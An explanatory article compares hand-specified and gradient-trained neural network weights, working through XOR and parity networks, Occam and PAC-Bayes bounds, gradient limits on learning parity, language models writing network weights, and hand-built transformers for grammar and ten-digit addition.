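# Hand-specified and learned weights in neural networks: sample efficiency and interpretability

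## Setting a network's weights by hand or by training

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small arithmetic units. Its weights are the numbers that determine what it computes. Most networks get their weights from gradient training, in which a computer runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. When there are no right answers to copy, as in many games, training uses a reward instead of the error.

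Someone who knows how a task works can also choose each weight by reasoning, as a programmer chooses each line of a program. A compiler can derive the weights from an existing program, and in 2026 large language models began to write small working networks as well. Weights set in any of these ways are *hand-specified*, even if no human was involved, and whoever or whatever chose them is the *designer*. Weights from gradient training are *learned*.

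Researchers hope that networks with hand-specified weights will need fewer examples and that people will understand them better. Both hopes are easier to judge by looking at a small network.

### Units, weights and layers

A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and one more number, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. The bias therefore sets a threshold. For example, a unit with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1 outputs zero unless its inputs add up to more than 1.

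Units that take the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the final output are called "hidden" because the training examples give target values only for the final output. The architecture is the number of layers and units and the connections between them. People often use "weights" to mean both weights and biases.

The usual first example is exclusive or, XOR, a function of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It returns 1 when exactly one input is 1. A network with no hidden layer cannot compute it. Such a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The input (0, 0) requires b = 0, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then require both weights to be 1, and the output for (1, 1) comes to 2 where it should be 0. By squared error the best such a network can do is to output 0.5 for everything, as the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*,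 from Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's *Deep Learning* (2016), works out. Two hidden ReLU units are enough to fix this, and the chapter gives the weights:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y = h₁ − 2h₂ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unit h₁ counts how many inputs are on. The unit h₂ is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise, so subtracting it twice cancels the unwanted 2 from h₁. The network has nine parameters (four input weights, two hidden biases, two output weights and an output bias of zero), and each can be explained in one line.

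### The same network under gradient training

Gradient training starts with the same architecture, with its weights set to small random numbers. The loss J is the squared difference between the output and the right answer, averaged over the four inputs. For each weight w, the computer finds the slope ∂J/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases, and replaces w with w − η ∂J/∂w. The learning rate η is a small number that sets the step size.

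Suppose that eight of the nine numbers above are right, but the last output weight is −1 instead of −2. The network then answers three inputs correctly and gives 1 for (1, 1), so J = 0.25. A designer would change only the faulty weight, whereas a gradient step with η = 0.1 changes all nine numbers, because they all contributed to the wrong output. The faulty weight moves only from −1 to −1.05, while the other output weight, which was correct, drops from 1 to 0.9. The loss falls to about 0.10, but the output for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which had been exactly 1, is now about 0.66. Later steps have to correct this, and nothing in the procedure favours whole numbers.

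This is why *Deep Feedforward Networks* says that gradient descent would usually miss "clean, easily understood, integer-valued solutions" like the one in the table. Training could also reach very many other solutions, because multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Trained networks can differ in method as well as scaling. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) identified six qualitatively distinct XOR solutions in a sweep that produced 296 converged two-unit networks.

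Training sometimes fails to find a solution. In *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks*, Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016) trained two-unit ReLU networks from random starting weights and counted how many solved XOR. Plain gradient descent succeeded in 23% of runs, and Adam, a popular refinement of it, in 28%. One cause is that a ReLU unit outputs zero and passes no gradient back when its sum is negative. If every unit in a layer outputs zero on some example, training gets no signal for fitting that example. With seven hidden units, the success rates rose to 89% and 97%. Networks with two sigmoid units, an older and smoother type, succeeded in 90% of runs under gradient descent, so the low rates are specific to very small ReLU networks. Adding five spare units helps a ReLU network learn XOR but makes the result harder to interpret.

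Larger networks show a similar contrast. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) compared networks for the computer game Breakout. In two networks written by language models, 4% and 6% of the weights were nonzero, and those weights had median sizes of 10 and 30. In a trained network, nearly all the weights were nonzero, and their median size was 0.08.

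Most language models are transformers, which add a residual stream and attention to the networks described above. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each. Every layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. In one small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, the stream has 1,024 numbers per token (Barry, 2026, *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*). Attention moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies one token's query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and adds the average of the values, weighted by those shares, to the stream. Ordinary layers of units sit between the attention layers. A designer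 can set all of these matrices by hand, for instance so that attention copies information from each token to the next.

### From hand-wired nets to weight-space programming

The oldest artificial neural networks were not trained. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) treated a neuron as an all-or-none device. It fires when enough of its excitatory inputs fire together and no inhibitory input is active. They showed how to combine such neurons to realise a class of logical expressions, and their proof also gives a method for "constructing nervous nets to order".

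McCulloch and Pitts's worked example explains an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin only for a moment. The net has one receptor for heat and one for cold. The neuron for the sensation of heat fires if the heat receptor fired one time step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and did not fire two steps earlier. The neuron for cold fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. A reader can derive from these rules that the heat neuron also fires once after a long cold touch ends, which the description of the illusion does not specify. McCulloch and Pitts set learning aside by substituting an equivalent net with fixed connections for any net that changes with experience.

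Training took over from hand design in stages. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the late 1950s adjusted its weights from labelled examples, and backpropagation, an efficient way to compute the gradient for every layer, later made it practical to train deep networks. For decades people still designed the input features of learning systems by hand. Each task took specialists a long time, and little of their work carried over from, say, speech to vision. Deep learning replaced most of those features with learned ones. The size of networks was another reason to train the weights, because a person can work out nine numbers but a practical network may have billions. *Deep Feedforward Networks* uses gradient descent to find them.

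Language models have greatly reduced the labour of setting weights by hand, at least for small networks. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, published on 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) at MIT used the name "weight-space programming" for having a language model read, write or edit another network's weights without gradient training. They reported, among other things, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write small game-playing networks from scratch. Others took up the method within weeks, and *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) applied it to steering a real tractor. The method is easily confused with an older idea, the "fast weight programmer", in which one network outputs the weights of another. As *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) points out, a fast weight programmer's first network is produced by gradient training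 for that purpose, whereas a general language model is not and reasons its way to the weights.

### Who sets the weights, and how many of them

A person can still set a network's weights by hand, but it is slow work. The essay *Hard-Coding Neural Computation* describes transformers and simpler networks whose author chose all the weights by inspection. The networks translate English into French on a toy corpus of about 150 sentences, judge whether sentences are grammatical and score the sentiment of reviews. The author found the work "a lot like programming", but harder. He did it partly by naming each direction in the vector space, so that the vector for "cat" is the sum of three labelled directions, for the animal, for the singular and for nouns. The directions in a trained network come without such labels.

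A compiler applies a fixed procedure to a program or a set of rules, so the same program always gives the same weights. The program must already specify how to do the task. Language models are less predictable, and researchers use them in different ways. Goworek and colleagues asked models for all the weights in a single reply, without tools or a chance to test the weights. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, let an agent revise its network 30 to 50 times and showed it the accuracy on 200 visible examples after each attempt. Neither method uses gradient training, but the second gives the designer considerable help from data. Language models also work somewhat like compilers, since Goworek and colleagues conclude that the models first design a rule-based strategy and then translate it into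 weights.

A designer can specify all or part of a network by hand. For XOR, full specification means choosing all nine numbers. A looser option is to use hand-specified numbers as starting values and let gradient training adjust them. Looser still, the designer can fix only the signs, so that one hidden unit adds to the output and the other subtracts from it, and leave the sizes to training. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) does something close to this for a different small problem, fitting a linear function with ReLU units. With two hidden units, training did not reliably reach the best solution, and the paper's convergence theorem assumes the correct signs at the start. In the loosest option, the designer fixes only which units exist and how they connect, and training has to find all nine numbers. The 23% of runs that succeeded above were trained this way.

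Some networks combine weights set by a program with weights set by training. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* (2026), Kim had a language model write a program that fills over 97% of a network's stored weights, and trained the rest. The program fills them with statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text, so these weights needed a lot of data even though they needed no gradient training.

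### What would count as evidence

Both hopes concern inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others before it sees data. If the last row of the XOR table is hidden, the other three rows fit the sum x₁ + x₂, which gives 2 for (1, 1), but they also fit "or", which gives 1, and XOR, which gives 0. Which of these a network learns therefore depends on its inductive bias. In gradient training, that bias comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser. Takehi and colleagues describe the biases that the field has encoded in optimisers such as Adam as rather simplistic. Full hand-specification is the extreme case, in which the designer settles the answer for every input in advance. The network then needs no examples if the designer's rule is correct, but no number of examples will fix a wrong rule unless somebody revises it.

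Sample efficiency is how well a network performs for a given number of examples or steps of experience. The hand-specified XOR network needed no training examples because its designer already knew the truth table, which is the complete set of examples. The designer's prior knowledge complicates most real comparisons too. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) found that written weights did better on new levels of an unpublished game than weights learned in the same network, and attributes this to the designer's access to the game's source code, which contained information that the example levels did not. *Hard-Coding Neural Computation* argues that comparing accuracies on small data is unfair to gradient descent, because a programmer who already speaks English can anticipate cases that no example has shown. A language model that sets the weights brings even more prior knowledge,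 because it was trained on a large part of the internet.

The strongest support for the claim would come from a test in which a designer and a learner start from the same examples, use the same architecture and are evaluated on the same held-out data, which neither has seen before. The trained network must also be well tuned. If the designer also has the rules, a win may reflect the usefulness of the rules more than that of the method, though that can be useful to know when rules are available. It would count against the claim if the trained network caught up after a modest number of examples, or if the advantage disappeared on tasks whose rules nobody can write down. In an early result of the second kind, GPT-6 Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged about 50% in tests by Goworek and colleagues, while comparing each image with the average image of every digit gave 82%.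 Astra had seen no images, so this comparison is also uneven, but it suggests that a verbal idea of a "9" is little help in recognising one from pixels.

A network is interpretable to the extent that a reader can correctly state what it computes and predict what it will do. The designer's notes are poor evidence of this because they may be wrong or make sense only to the designer. If a new reader can predict the network's outputs, including its mistakes, from the weights alone, that is better evidence. In a related test by Mehta and colleagues, one language model session describes a network in at most 200 words, and a new session must rebuild it from only the description and the task. Such a test needs a control without the description, because a capable reader could build a working network for a task like addition anyway.

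The claim would fail if readers did equally well on trained networks of the same size for the same task. It would also be weaker if the benefit came from sparseness. A network that uses 4% of its weights is easier to read than a full one, however its weights were set, and training can also produce sparse networks by penalising or removing small weights. A fair comparison therefore uses hand-specified and trained networks that are equally sparse and equally good at the task.

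## Theory: why specified weights might need fewer examples

A network with hand-specified weights could need fewer examples for three different reasons. The designer may supply information that a learner would have to get from examples. Writing down the solution may avoid a search that gradient training handles badly. Or the saving may be only apparent, because nobody counted what the designer had learned beforehand. Most experiments mix these reasons, so it helps to consider each separately first.

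### Prior information and the Occam bound

Suppose that a network answers m examples correctly. How often will it be wrong on new inputs? A rule with an error rate of ε gets m independent examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). For a single rule this soon becomes tiny. If there are a million rules to pick from, however, the chance that at least one bad rule survives can be up to a million times larger. A description of L bits can single out one of 2^L rules, so the chance is then at most 2^L e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the Occam bound, which Karlin (2017), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*, derives in these steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all m examples and has an L-bit description satisfies

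error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

The name comes from Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, where "simple" means "short to describe". The table shows the bound applied to a small network, for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

| What the examples have to settle | Bits (L) | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,994 free weights of 32 bits each | 191,808 | about 2.66 million |
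| 5,994 weights, of which 240 are nonzero and take one of 16 values | about 2,410 | about 33,500 |
| A network with a 200-bit description | 200 | 2,833 |
| Whether one network, fixed beforehand, is good enough | 0 | 60 |

In the second row, 4% of the weights are nonzero, as in one of the Breakout networks that language models wrote. Recording the positions of the nonzero weights takes about 1,450 bits, and recording their values takes 960. A description of 200 bits is possible only if the weights follow a pattern, such as "every input weight is 1". The last row is a different kind of case, which *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) treats separately. If a designer writes the network from the rules of the task without looking at any examples, the examples are needed only to test it, and 60 correct answers out of 60 are enough.

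The bound depends on the length of the description, not on who wrote it. If someone prunes a trained network to 240 nonzero weights, each with 16 possible values, and the network still fits all the examples, the second row applies to it too. Setting weights by hand therefore helps to the extent that designers produce shorter descriptions than training does, or can choose between descriptions without examples.

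The bound applies only if the description language is fixed before anyone sees the examples, as Langford stresses, though the choice of network may depend on them. If the language could also depend on the examples, a designer could look at the data, write a network with thousands of arbitrary weights and define a language in which the single bit 0 stands for that network. The examples must also be independent and come from the same source as the later inputs. Successive frames of a game are not independent, and new levels can differ systematically from old ones, so the bound cannot explain why a network succeeds on new levels.

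The network must also get every example right. For networks that make some mistakes, Langford gives a weaker bound: the true error exceeds the observed error by at most √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m). For the 200-bit network, keeping that gap below five percentage points takes about 28,300 examples, ten times as many as before.

### Why the bound is loose for trained networks

The 2.66 million figure is an upper limit, and a trained network of this size may need far fewer examples. The figure assumes that training could produce any of the 2^191,808 possible weight settings, and that telling them apart takes all 191,808 bits. In practice, trained networks can be described in far fewer bits than their weight counts suggest.

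In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured how far trained networks can be compressed. They fixed random starting weights θ₀ and trained only a much smaller vector w, with the network's weights given by θ = θ₀ + Pw for a fixed random matrix P. They then rounded the entries of w to a few values, which were also learned in training, and compressed the result. They used the compressed size in a refined variant of the Occam bound, which guaranteed an error of at most 11.6% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 58.2% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 93.5% on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). These were the best limits of their kind at the time, but they are far above the errors that good networks make. Guessing on ImageNet gives an error of 99.9%, so the last guarantee is only a little better than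 chance.

Lotfi and colleagues lowered the limits to 1.4%, 16.6% and 40.9% by using part of the training data to shape the description language and applying the bound to the rest. But a network fitted only to the first part and checked on the rest got comparable guarantees. The improvement therefore came mostly from holding out data, as in the last row of the table, rather than from compression.

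As the bound suggests, networks that compress better tend to generalize better. Lotfi and colleagues found that networks compress well when the data have structure and much less well when the pixels or labels are shuffled, which also ruins performance on new images. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimated description length from the training run itself. Their method trains a network on the first block of examples, counts the bits needed to encode the next block's labels using the network's predictions, adds that block to the training data and repeats. It then subtracts the bits that the final network needs for the same labels. In theory, the remainder limits the expected description length of the trained weights when the network fits its data almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the remainder had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between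 training and test error.

Trained networks with shorter descriptions also tend to perform better on new data. But we can't infer how many examples a network needs from its number of weights, and Yang and colleagues say researchers still debate whether Occam-style reasoning applies at all to networks with more weights than they need.

### Parity is easy to write

The Occam bound assumes someone has found a short rule that fits the examples, but it doesn't account for how hard the rule is to find. Parity shows how much this difficulty can matter. The parity of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise, so XOR is parity with n = 2.

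The hand-specified XOR network extends to any n with one hidden ReLU unit per bit. Let s be the number of ones among the inputs, which a unit gets by giving every input a weight of 1. The units are

h₁ = ReLU(s), h₂ = ReLU(s − 1), h₃ = ReLU(s − 2), …, hₙ = ReLU(s − n + 1)

and the output is

y = h₁ − 2h₂ + 2h₃ − 2h₄ + …

with the signs alternating up to hₙ. As s grows, the output first rises by 1. At s = 1 the second unit switches on and turns the rise into a fall, at s = 2 the third unit turns it back into a rise, and so on. For four bits this gives:

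| Ones (s) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | y = h₁ − 2h₂ + 2h₃ − 2h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A designer can make the network compute the parity of only some of the bits by setting the input weights of the others to 0. For 30 bits, the network has 900 input weights, but once the pattern of weights is known, 30 bits are enough to specify which inputs to include. By the Occam bound, 476 examples would then suffice for an error of at most 5%.

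About 40 random examples are almost always enough to identify which subset of 30 bits a parity function uses. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all possible inputs, so each example rules out about half of the wrong subsets. There are about a billion subsets, so after 40 examples the expected number of wrong ones that still fit is about 0.001. Each example also gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination can solve these equations to find the right subset. For d bits, this takes on the order of d examples and d³ steps, as Kim and Suzuki (2024) point out in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*.

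### Gradients carry almost no signal about which parity is the target

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) tried to train a network to compute parities. They picked a random subset of the d input bits and labelled random inputs +1 or −1 according to the parity of the bits in that subset. The network was given the inputs and labels but not the subset. It had 10d hidden ReLU units, several times as many as it needed to represent any parity. Its accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 it did no better than guessing.

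Local minima are not the reason. For squared error, the slope of the loss for one weight is the average over all inputs of

(network's output − target) × g

where g is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The first part, output × g, is the same for every possible target. Everything that the gradient reveals about the target is therefore in the average of target × g, the correlation between the two. Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, and a function cannot correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions at once. Its squared correlations with all 2^d parities add up to at most the average of g². For a randomly chosen parity, the expected squared correlation is at most that average divided by 2^d. Summing over the weights gives the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues:

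variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G² / 2^d

where G² is an upper limit on the average squared length of the vector of all the g's. The architecture affects only G, so a deeper or wider network does not remove the factor of 2^d.

For d = 30, this makes the squared signal about a billionth of G², so the signal is typically about 1/33,000 of G. Training on batches also adds random noise, which at the start of training has a squared size of roughly G²/B when gradients are averaged over B examples. A batch would therefore need about a billion examples for the signal to be as large as the noise. Forty examples contain enough information to identify the answer, but the noise in their average gradient is far larger than the signal.

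The theorem assumes that the target is chosen at random and hidden. If the target is known in advance, no search is needed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note, for example, that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are uniformly random. If most bits were usually 0, for instance, single bits would correlate with the parity, and training could use that correlation.

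A weak signal at each step also does not prove that a whole training run must fail. To prove that, the 2017 paper assumes that each gradient has a tiny but arbitrary error. Kim and Suzuki point out that a later theorem of this kind, by Wies and colleagues (2023), holds only for certain adversarial errors, which hide the signal. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) accepted the argument as strong intuition but objected that it did not rule out stochastic gradient descent, which trains on small random batches. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) then showed that such training can learn parities in polynomial time if the batches are small enough and the starting weights are carefully chosen, though the choice does not depend on which parity is the target. Small batches matter because the gradient on a single example can reveal that example, whereas an average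 over many cannot. Because this exception relies on carefully designed starting weights, it does not show that training from ordinary random weights can succeed.

### Supervising the intermediate steps

A designer can also make the search easier without setting any weights, by supplying labels for intermediate results. In a second experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to look at k small images, each containing one line, and determine whether the number of lines with a given slope was odd or even. Training on only the final answer worked for one or two images and failed completely for three. Training that also used a label for the slope in each image quickly reached a good solution for every k they tried, with 2,500 training steps instead of 20,000.

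Kim and Suzuki proved a sharper result of this kind. They split a parity of k bits into a tree of two-bit parities, which a one-layer transformer computes step by step. For example, if the parity depends on eight of 16 bits, one step might combine bits 1 and 4, and a later step would combine the result with the result from another pair. They proved that gradient methods trained only on the final answers need more than polynomially many steps when the number of relevant bits grows in proportion to the input, again under adversarial errors in the gradient. If training also supplies the correct value of every intermediate step, the transformer learns any parity in a single gradient update.

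This is a large change, but the designer has now put much of the solution into the labels and the architecture instead of the weights. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of 16 and only 120 ways to choose two, so a label for one pair makes the search much smaller. The network's nonlinear function is also fixed in advance to convert the average of two bits into their parity, so training only has to find which positions attention should combine. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) finds the same contrast for the parity of all input bits. Its learning bound is favourable when a transformer writes out intermediate steps and much less favourable when it does not.

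### When a language model does the search

If short rules need few examples but are hard to find, a language model might help find them. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues tested this in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), using Python programs instead of weights. They gave a model 100 labelled examples, let it propose up to five programs and kept the one that made the fewest mistakes on another 100. They then measured that program's accuracy on 10,000 new inputs.

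One task was to compute the parity of ten hidden bits out of 100, which could be any of about 17 trillion subsets. Given 200 examples and tools for running code, OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking reached 100% accuracy, while networks trained on the same examples stayed near 50%. A 75-million-parameter network trained on 100,000 examples fitted them all but still scored only 50.7% on new ones. If a program as short as the reference solution had fitted those 100,000 examples, the Occam bound would have guaranteed at least 99.5% accuracy on new inputs.

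The paper also proves that training with b-bit gradients takes at least √N / 2^b examples, up to a constant factor, to find one of N possible parities. For this task √N is about 4 million, so the lower bound is about 16,000 examples with 8-bit gradients but less than one with 32-bit gradients. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the theorem for networks of the usual precision.

It is weaker evidence for language models as designers of weights. Without tools, GPT-5-Thinking scored 50.4% on the same task, so ordinary computation probably did much of the searching. Once someone knows which bits matter, it is easy to put them into the parity network above. The advantage was smaller on other tasks. On a function built from the cryptographic algorithm SHA-256, which also has a short program, every method stayed close to chance. On five ordinary tables of data, such as predicting income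 from census records, the language model's programs were about as accurate as standard learning methods. Parity is an extreme case because no small group of bits gives any hint of the answer, while most practical data contain many partial hints that gradients can use.

### Counting what the designer already knew

Singhal and colleagues also asked for a program that recognises 100-digit prime numbers. In one recorded run on 100 examples, GPT-5-Thinking first tried simple rules about digits, then rules about remainders, and finally the Miller–Rabin test, a standard way to check whether a large number is prime. The examples helped it recognise the task, but the test came from its training data. In a variant that added 47 to each number before testing it, accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6%, even though the program needs only one extra addition.

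In the Occam bound, such knowledge acts as a better description language. Assigning a rule probability P is equivalent to giving it a description of log₂(1/P) bits, so a rule that a language model is likely to propose has a short description. The analysis by Singhal and colleagues separates the contribution of this knowledge from that of the examples. Each of five proposals must have about a 52% chance of being good for there to be a 97.5% chance that at least one is. A proposal's chance of being good depends largely on what the model learned earlier. The second 100 examples are used only to check the proposals. If the chosen program gets all of them right, its error is at most 4.6% with 95% confidence, because the bound has to allow for only five candidates.

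This reasoning is valid only if the designer does not already know the test. A language model may have been trained on a public game, its solutions or the test data. In that case the description language was not fixed beforehand, and the bound does not apply. Even without such leaks, "60 examples" or "no examples" counts only the examples used in the last step and leaves out whatever was needed to produce a designer who could do that step.

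A fair comparison would record every source of information and, as far as possible, give the trained network something equivalent.

| Source | What the designer may have used | Something equivalent for the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Examples or game levels seen while designing | The same examples or levels |
| Rules | A description of the task or a simulator's source code | Training data generated from the rules |
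| Feedback | Scores and failure reports between attempts | The same number of scores for tuning |
| Prior knowledge | Education, or a language model's training data | Weights pretrained on related data |

Knowing the rules can make the largest difference. A learner with access to a simulator can generate as many examples as it needs, so it is limited by computing time rather than data. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, only the designers had the games' source code, so the paper describes its result as one that "compares information access".

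Checking a network against examples also gives its designer information about them. Suppose a designer never sees the examples but makes 50 attempts, learning after each one how many of 200 the network got right. Each score has 201 possible values, so the 50 scores carry at most 383 bits. If the designer's method is otherwise fixed, these bits determine the final network and count as its description. Langford describes a similar approach, in which the record of a learning algorithm's choices serves as the description of the result. At 383 bits, the Occam bound requires about 5,400 examples to guarantee an error of at most 5%, so it guarantees nothing from a perfect score on the 200. A perfect score on 60 fresh examples would be enough for the 5% guarantee.

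Prior knowledge is the hardest of a designer's advantages for a trained network to match, but pretraining can also supply it. Lotfi and colleagues found that starting from a pretrained network shortens the description of what training adds and improves the guarantee. A network trained from random weights is therefore a weak baseline for judging weights specified by a language model. A pretrained network would often be a better baseline, although its earlier data may be less relevant to the task than a textbook.

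### A wrong specification costs accuracy

Information from a designer helps only if it is correct. XOR and OR have the same first three rows in their tables, so a designer who fills in 0 for a hidden last row is right only if the function is XOR. More generally, a simple form of the no-free-lunch theorem states that if every way of labelling the unseen inputs with 0 or 1 is equally likely, every method of predicting them is right half the time on average, so a preference that helps on some tasks must hurt on others.

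The Occam bound gives a guarantee if a short rule fits the examples, but it does not ensure that one will, and which rules are short depends on the language used to write them. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) asks whether there is any rational reason to expect a preference for simplicity to reduce error. The bound alone does not provide one for an arbitrary language. The reason has to come from knowledge of the task, which a good designer contributes.

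How much a designer's mistake matters depends on how many examples are available. Suppose a designer's rule is wrong on 10% of inputs, and a learner is choosing among rules with 200-bit descriptions, one of which is correct. The bound guarantees that the learner's error is below 10% after about 1,420 examples, provided it can find a rule that fits them all. The learner's error can keep falling after that, while the designer's stays at 10%. With only a few examples, the designer's rule may well be the better choice. Detecting the mistake takes far less data than learning the task, since a rule with an error of 10% has only about a 1 in 550 chance of passing 60 random checks.

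Small mistakes in some specifications cause large errors. If the parity network omits one of the bits that count, its answers are right exactly half the time, no better than guessing, even though nearly all its weights are correct. A designer who is unsure can specify less, such as only the signs of the weights or which units share them, and leave the rest to training. Training then has more to determine from the examples and more possible weights to search.

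## Hand-built networks and what training finds for the same task

Writing down a network that solves a task proves that a network of that kind and size can solve it. Gradient training might find the same network, find a different one, or fail to find one that works. Several projects have both built a network by hand and trained one for the same task, usually a small puzzle with exact rules.

### An attention head written by hand

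*Hard-Coding Neural Computation* builds language networks by hand, which is unusual because English has no complete set of rules. It writes each weight matrix as a list of connections between named directions, so "adjective>licensed" means a weight of 1 from the "adjective" direction to the "licensed" direction. The sentiment network is recurrent, so it reads a sentence word by word and passes its state from each word to the next. A word list sorts words into types such as positive ("good"), negation ("not") and intensifier ("very"). The weight that carries a negation forward is 1, so "not" stays in the state for the words that follow, while the weight for intensifiers is 0.5, so "very" fades. A reader can also find gaps by checking the connections. The word list has types for "but" and for exclamation marks, but no weight connects either of them to the score, so neither can change it.

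The grammar checker is a transformer, and its author explains one attention head in detail. "She saw a red apple" is grammatical, but "She saw a red" usually is not, because the adjective has nothing to modify. The head adds a mark, "licensed", to an adjective that comes before a noun. For the first sentence, its settings are:

| Token | Query matches | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | filler | filler | none |
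| she | filler | none | none |
| saw | filler | verb | licensed |
| a | filler | none | none |
| red | noun | adjective | licensed |
| apple | filler | noun | licensed |
| end marker | filler | filler | none |

The query of "red" matches only the key of "apple". The author multiplies all the scores by a large number before the network converts them into shares, so "red" draws almost entirely on "apple" and receives its value, "licensed". The other tokens' queries match the start and end markers, whose values are empty, so those tokens don't change. A later layer can then reject any sentence that contains an unlicensed adjective.

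In "She saw a red", no key matches the query of "red", so all its scores are zero. The worked example mistakenly gives an output of zero too. Equal scores produce equal shares, and two of the six tokens ("saw" and "red" itself) have the value "licensed", so "red" would receive a third of a mark. The full head should avoid this because it also has a positional part that points each word to the next one, here the end marker. The example leaves that part out as unnecessary. Even a careful designer can therefore be slightly wrong about how a head with a handful of rules works.

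The post gives no accuracy on held-out sentences. Its author points out that a programmer who sees a failure will fix it, so hand-specified networks do unusually well on the sentences used to develop them, just as trained networks do on their training data. The programmer's knowledge of English also gives hand-specified networks an unfair advantage on such small corpora. The author wants to build one that can compete with a trained transformer of similar size on a modern dataset, which might take several person-years. A commenter doubts this would work because people have tried to parse language with hand-written rules for decades and now generally agree that some learning from data is necessary.

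### Ten-digit addition

Arithmetic allows a cleaner comparison, because designers know the whole rule and anyone can check the result. In AdderBoard, a public contest that Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains, entrants try to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. The test has 10,000 random pairs and ten edge cases. The network must write the answer one digit at a time, and the surrounding code may not do any of the addition. The contest ranks hand-specified and trained networks separately.

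To add two ten-digit numbers, a network has to line up the digits, add each pair and pass on the carries. Attention can line up the digits. Corresponding digits are 11 places apart (ten digits and a plus sign), so a positional signal that repeats every 11 places gives them the same code. Ordinary units can add the pairs.

If the network writes the units digit first, it can recover each carry by subtracting the digit it just wrote from the sum of the two input digits in that column. The difference is 9 or 10 if there was a carry and 0 or −1 if there wasn't, so a single threshold anywhere between 0 and 9 can tell the two cases apart. In 57 + 68, for example, the units add up to 15 and the network writes 5. The difference is 10, which means there was a carry, so the tens come to 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 and the network writes 2. The tens digits alone add up to 11, and 11 − 2 = 9, which also means a carry,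 so the last digit is 1.

*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes another hand-specified network, which has 36 parameters and adds without carries, starting with the leading digit. Its attention scores make each digit count ten times as much as the digit to its right, so the attention output is proportional to the sum of the two numbers. The network subtracts the digits it has already written, then outputs the digit d for which d + 0.5 is closest to the remainder. If the answer is 132, the first remainder is 1.32 hundreds, which is closest to 1.5, so the first digit is 1. The next remainder is 3.2 tens, which gives 3. The last remainder is exactly 2, halfway between 1.5 and 2.5, so the network has to break the tie upward to output 2.

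This network stores the whole sum in a single number, which takes 11 decimal digits of precision. Standard 32-bit numbers have about seven, so the network uses 64-bit ones. Its author doubts that training could find this solution, because the very large output scores would make training unstable and almost nobody trains in 64-bit precision.

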